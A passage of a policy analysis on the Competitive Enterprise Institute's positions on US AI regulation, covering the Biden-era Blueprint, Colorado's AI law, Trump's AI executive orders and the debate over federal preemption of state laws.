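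The other witness, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raised a concern closer to CEI's. He objected to the order's "open-ended language" about algorithmic discrimination and to its encouragement of the FTC. He said that together they "open the door to a new regulatory regime" without express authority from Congress.

Chilson explained how voluntary guidance documents can acquire legal consequences. The FTC may act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a company says it follows a standard and does not, the FTC can call that deception. If a company ignores widely accepted practices, the FTC can cite that as evidence of unfairness, as it has in some data security cases. This is the most plausible way the Blueprint could lead to a penalty for a private firm. But the FTC would still be applying a law that Congress passed, so the dispute would be about how far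 that law extends.

Recent Supreme Court decisions have made such extensions riskier for agencies. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance must show clear authorization from Congress. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024), the Court ended *Chevron* deference, the 40-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so judges now decide for themselves what the statute means.

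Either decision is unlikely to stop a regulator from making lenders explain credit refusals, because Congress wrote that duty into law. An FTC rule requiring every company to test its automated systems for disparities would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge, since the FTC would have to base that power on a general ban on unfair practices. The decisions have little bearing on OMB's instructions to agencies about their own software.

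### What became of these measures

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Thierer had noted in his testimony that another president could undo it "with the stroke of a pen". OMB's memorandum remained in effect a little longer. In March, a coalition led by the ACLU (2025) urged the new administration to keep the memorandum's provisions on notice and transparency, and pointed out that they built on orders from Trump's first term.

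OMB replaced the memorandum on April 3, 2025. For "high-impact" AI, the new version, M-25-21, still requires testing, impact assessments, human oversight and a way to appeal. It drops the separate requirements to assess equity and offer an opt-out.

The Blueprint's critics also worried about the states. In May 2024 Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a law on high-risk AI that R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* described as an attempt to eliminate "algorithmic discrimination" in advance. The Blueprint uses the same phrase, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data protection, the law closely followed a Connecticut bill. Even if the law had been directly linked to the Blueprint, Colorado would not have needed Congress's permission to pass it unless Congress had preempted the field.

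The Colorado law never took effect. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement that removes the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The remaining requirements look more like notice and explanation. An employer must describe an automated tool's role within 30 days if the tool materially influences a decision against someone, CFO Dive reported. Two months after the repeal, the Trump administration still singled out the old ban on algorithmic discrimination in a proposal against state AI laws, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

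Colorado's replacement statute is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The state's Department of Law published interim draft rules on October 6, 2026, and held a hearing on them on October 26. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organizations asked for stronger rules.

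## What did CEI propose instead, and did it judge President Trump's AI policy by the same standard?

CEI wanted Congress to stop states such as Colorado from writing their own AI laws, and Crews wanted Congress to put the tightest limits on the federal government. He put those limits into a model bill in 2024. After President Trump returned to office and adopted parts of CEI's program, Crews criticized Trump's plans in much the same terms he had used for Biden's, but CEI's official statements were friendlier to Trump.

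### Crews's "AI Bill of Rights"

Crews published the bill in a *Forbes* column in April 2024, about a week after OMB issued its memorandum on agencies' use of AI. He titled it "An AI Bill of Rights" partly to take the phrase back from the government, as he explained in CEI's summary of the column. He thought government misuse of AI was arguably more urgent than private misuse, because injured people can already sue companies.

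CEI's *Model Legislation On Artificial Intelligence To Regulate Government, Not Big Tech* (2024), an excerpt from the column, includes some of his evidence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that 20 agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, such as analyzing drone photographs and border camera footage. All but about 200 were still only planned, so Congress could have stopped most of them before they started.

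The bill's first group of provisions would ban federal funding of private AI projects to end, in Crews's words, "so-called public-private partnerships". An agency can attach conditions to a grant, and a company that wants the money will meet them even though no regulation requires it. Crews developed this point in the second part of CEI's *Misalignment by design*, a 2026 essay in which he classed subsidies and procurement mandates as forms of regulation. But the ban could also cut off public money for research that no company expects to profit from, and without that money the largest firms might dominate the field even more.

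The second group would limit how the government uses AI. Crews was worried about surveillance, censorship and "remote regulation via the Internet-of-Things", meaning control through everyday devices connected to the internet. He later gave the example of a remote kill switch in a private car, which would let officials enforce a rule without first going to court. In his June 2026 paper, *Welcome to the Machine*, Crews also called for a ban on AI in warrantless surveillance sweeps and wanted agencies to use less AI in general.

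The third group would protect privacy and civil liberties when the government misuses AI. Crews described it only in general terms in CEI's summary, but later versions of his program included protection for "dissident speech of all kinds". He also came to emphasize insurance. He wanted the government to make fewer promises to cover contractors' losses, because such promises give contractors less reason to buy insurance or prevent accidents.

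| | The Blueprint | Crews's model bill |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it would bind | Nobody by law; OSTP addressed it to governments and companies | The federal government, if Congress passed it |
| Whom it would protect | Anyone whose rights, opportunities or access to services an automated system could affect | People facing federal agencies, and companies facing federal direction |
| Who would enforce it | Agencies or Congress, through later measures | Crews named no enforcer in CEI's summary |
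| Remedy for private harm | Testing, notice and explanation, human alternatives | Existing law and lawsuits |

Both documents would limit some government uses of AI. Suppose a state agency uses federal money to run software that wrongly accuses someone of unemployment fraud. OSTP would want the agency to test the software, tell the person about it and offer a human reviewer. Crews would rather have the government use less of this kind of software. He would also restrict surveillance more than OSTP would, since OSTP made exceptions for police and security agencies. But his bill would give nothing new to a job applicant rejected by a private employer's hiring tool.

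In CEI's summary, Crews mentioned OMB's memorandum as new guidance but did not assess the limits it placed on agencies, even though those limits were the closest policy in force to what he wanted.

### Existing law, no AI agency, and preemption

CEI's agenda for the Congress that convened in January 2025 is more conventional. The chapter *Artificial intelligence* lists as its experts Broughel and Jessica Melugin, who directs CEI's Center for Technology and Innovation. In it, CEI asked Congress to rely on existing regulators and update their rules where necessary. CEI opposed a federal AI agency, an international one modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and any requirement that developers obtain a license or approval before releasing a model. It argued that licensing would burden startups and open-source developers most. It also praised companies for voluntarily adopting ethical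 guidelines and repeated Broughel's four-step test for new rules.

At that point CEI gave preemption one cautious sentence, saying that when states passed "sweeping anti-innovation laws", Congress should "consider ways to pre-empt them". Later that year, in *CEI comments on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, Melugin and her colleague Alex Reinauer, writing on behalf of CEI, told OSTP that preemption was "likely the single best thing Congress could do" for AI. They argued that much AI is interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate, and that differing state rules hold American companies back in competing with China.

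They supported this with a count of about 1,000 state AI bills "enacted or pending". But companies do not have to comply with pending bills, and far fewer had passed. According to the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing House Democrats, 38 states adopted or enacted around 100 measures that year. Those measures could still be a serious burden, but CEI did not estimate their cost.

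Most of the comment concerned antitrust law. Melugin and Reinauer wanted the FTC and the Justice Department to review their 2023 merger guidelines and write new ones on collaboration between competitors, after a 90-day comment period and public hearings. The agencies had withdrawn their old collaboration guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. CEI was therefore asking for guidance documents, which Crews treats with suspicion. The two positions are compatible if the guidance only clarifies existing law, but CEI evidently thinks non-binding documents can be useful to companies.

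### Trump's December 2025 order

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. It authorizes the Justice Department to sue states and tells the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws. States with such laws could lose federal broadband money. The order also gives the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) a role in overriding state policy.

Melugin welcomed the order and said in CEI's *AI Executive Order preempts state regulation, promotes US competitiveness* that "Congress should codify this approach". Four days after the signing, Crews was more doubtful in CEI's *Trump's AI order*. He called some of the order necessary but wrote that it "does not so much deregulate AI as federalize it". He noted that the FCC's chairman had already responded with a plan to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models, and warned that a later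 administration could use such a standard to control what models produce.

The law firm Goodwin (2025) doubted that Trump could achieve by order what Congress had declined to enact, and the Center for American Progress called the order unlawful. Crews said only that Congress needed to reinforce it. The clearest case in which he tolerated from Trump a method he normally condemns is the threat to broadband money, which he accepted as "fine as a stopgap", although he wanted to abolish the program and thought the government was already using it to regulate indirectly.

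### The March 2026 framework and Blackburn's draft

Crews was much harsher the following March, when the White House sent Congress a framework for AI legislation. Two days earlier Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had released a 391-page draft bill. In CEI's *Trump's AI plan clears the field*, Crews wrote that Trump and Biden were "on converging tracks".

Blackburn's draft would give the FTC a role in how companies design and operate chatbots, and would provide for audits of high-risk systems for bias against political viewpoints. It would also have the Energy Department test advanced models and OMB enforce "Unbiased AI Principles" in federal contracting. Crews saw the contracting provision as steering companies through government purchases. Lander and Nelson had suggested using purchases this way in 2021, so on this point Crews held a Republican senator to the standard he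 applied to Democrats.

Crews was less careful about whose plan he was criticizing, often attributing the approach to "Trump/Blackburn" when most of the detailed provisions he listed came from Blackburn. The White House had opposed a new rulemaking body for AI and preferred existing regulators and industry standards, much as CEI had in its own agenda. Crews expected separate AI regulation for each sector to come next. He argued that the best federal law would mostly forbid the federal government to regulate AI, which went well beyond what CEI had asked of Congress a year earlier.

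### The 2026 order on advanced AI

Roll Call reported on June 4, 2026 that Trump had signed another AI order days earlier, which set up a voluntary federal process. Crews and Melugin responded in CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*. Crews said the administration "deserves credit" for rejecting licensing and advance approval of models, but warned that the government might favor certain "trusted partners" and turn voluntary cooperation into an unofficial system of AI governance. Melugin also approved of the decision not to require licenses but saw room for "future regulatory overreach".

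This is close to Crews's complaint about Biden's voluntary commitments in July 2023. His tone changed more than his argument. Biden's commitments did not require licenses either, but Crews gave Biden no credit for that. Biden had, however, asked for legislation at the same time.

Under Biden, Crews had treated the sitting President as the threat, but under Trump he often warned that a future progressive administration would take over the powers Trump was creating. He still criticized Trump over the government's purchase of a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and compared Trump's plans for AI with his taste for price controls.

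### "Misalignment by design"

In *Welcome to the Machine*, Crews applied his argument to a company, OpenAI, which had published a plan called *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* in April 2026. The plan proposed research funding, new public institutions and a fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. Crews wrote that the main danger was "misalignment by design", the deliberate fusion of government and industry. AI researchers use "misalignment" for systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend.

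Crews argued that a government that funds AI companies, buys from them and also regulates them will push them towards its own political goals. The companies may go along because subsidies and complicated rules protect them from smaller rivals. In his view, markets then lose their ability to discipline bad products. This explains why he distrusts voluntary agreements, since a company with large government contracts may find it hard to refuse one. But the argument does not establish that such close ties between government and companies cause more harm than faulty private systems, because Crews gave examples of political influence without comparing the two.

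Crews also came closer here than in his remarks on the Blueprint to accusing officials of acting without Congress. He predicted that the new layers of governance OpenAI wanted would "operate without clear legislative authorization", but he was discussing a company's proposal. In CEI's press release for the paper, he returned to his old title and said that a genuine "AI Bill of Rights" would "constrain government first".

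CEI's latest known statement on AI policy is *Misalignment by design*, which it had published by early September 2026. In it, Crews recommended "competitive federalism", property rights, liability and ordinary law, and opposed "preemptive national command-and-control".

### Can Congress preempt the states without regulating AI?

Crews wanted to use federal power against state AI laws and also to forbid most federal regulation of AI. These aims are compatible if Congress overrides state rules without replacing them, which Crews called "clean preemption". The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is a partial precedent. It let airlines set their own fares and barred states from regulating them, but federal officials continued to regulate safety.

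In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not simply order states not to legislate. A valid preemption law has to regulate private parties or give them rights, such as an airline's right to set fares without state interference. Crews would need Congress to create a similar right for AI companies.

The political difficulty is greater. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes preemption as replacing state laws with national standards, and many lawmakers expect those standards in return. A 2025 proposal for a moratorium on state AI rules came close to what Crews wanted. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it would have virtually eliminated state regulation aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

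Later proposals added federal duties. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. According to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026), the draft would also require the most advanced developers to report to the government and undergo outside audits, with possible fines. Crews had admitted in December 2025 that clean preemption was "likely unattainable" and that a federal law could turn out worse than some state laws, since people and companies can at least escape a state law by moving.

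CEI's official position gives less weight to that risk. In January 2026 Melugin signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) for CEI. The letter, also published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), asks Congress to suspend certain state AI laws "while a durable national framework is developed". Crews feared that Congress would attach such a framework to preemption.

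Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that by late November 2026 the technology industry had lost preemption fights in the Senate and in Connecticut, and Congress was considering a federal floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute expected the newly elected Congress to favor heavier regulation. But he pointed out that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto, and he hoped this would produce a lighter law.

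### What about people harmed by private systems?

Critics of preemption argue that it would leave people without protection from companies. The Congressional Progressive Caucus warned of an "unnecessary regulatory vacuum". Human Rights Watch's *Trump Administration Takes Aim at AI Accountability Laws* (2025) makes the same objection, citing workers fired by mistake and a person wrongly imprisoned because of AI. It suggests that the administration adopt the Blueprint instead, though the Blueprint is non-binding and would give those people no remedy.

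CEI argues that the law already covers the wrongs that matter. In the first part of *Misalignment by design*, Crews wrote that fraud, negligence and coercion remain wrong whether or not someone uses AI, so the country needs no special apparatus for AI. In principle, a company that harms people has to pay damages, and its insurer then charges more or demands safer practices. This can work well when a self-driving car injures someone, because the victim knows about the injury and has enough at stake to hire a lawyer.

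It works less well for a job applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her, and losing one interview may not justify a lawsuit. Crews conceded that "we have been negligent" in developing liability rules for harmful new technologies, but he considered government use of AI the greater danger and did not propose a remedy cheaper or faster than a lawsuit.

Preemption could also weaken the remedies CEI relies on, since much negligence and contract law is state law. The 2025 moratorium came to include an exception for laws that apply generally, and the coalition letter was limited to laws "specific to artificial intelligence", so victims could probably still bring ordinary lawsuits. But Congress could override disclosure rules like Colorado's, and without them the applicant may never learn she has a reason to sue.
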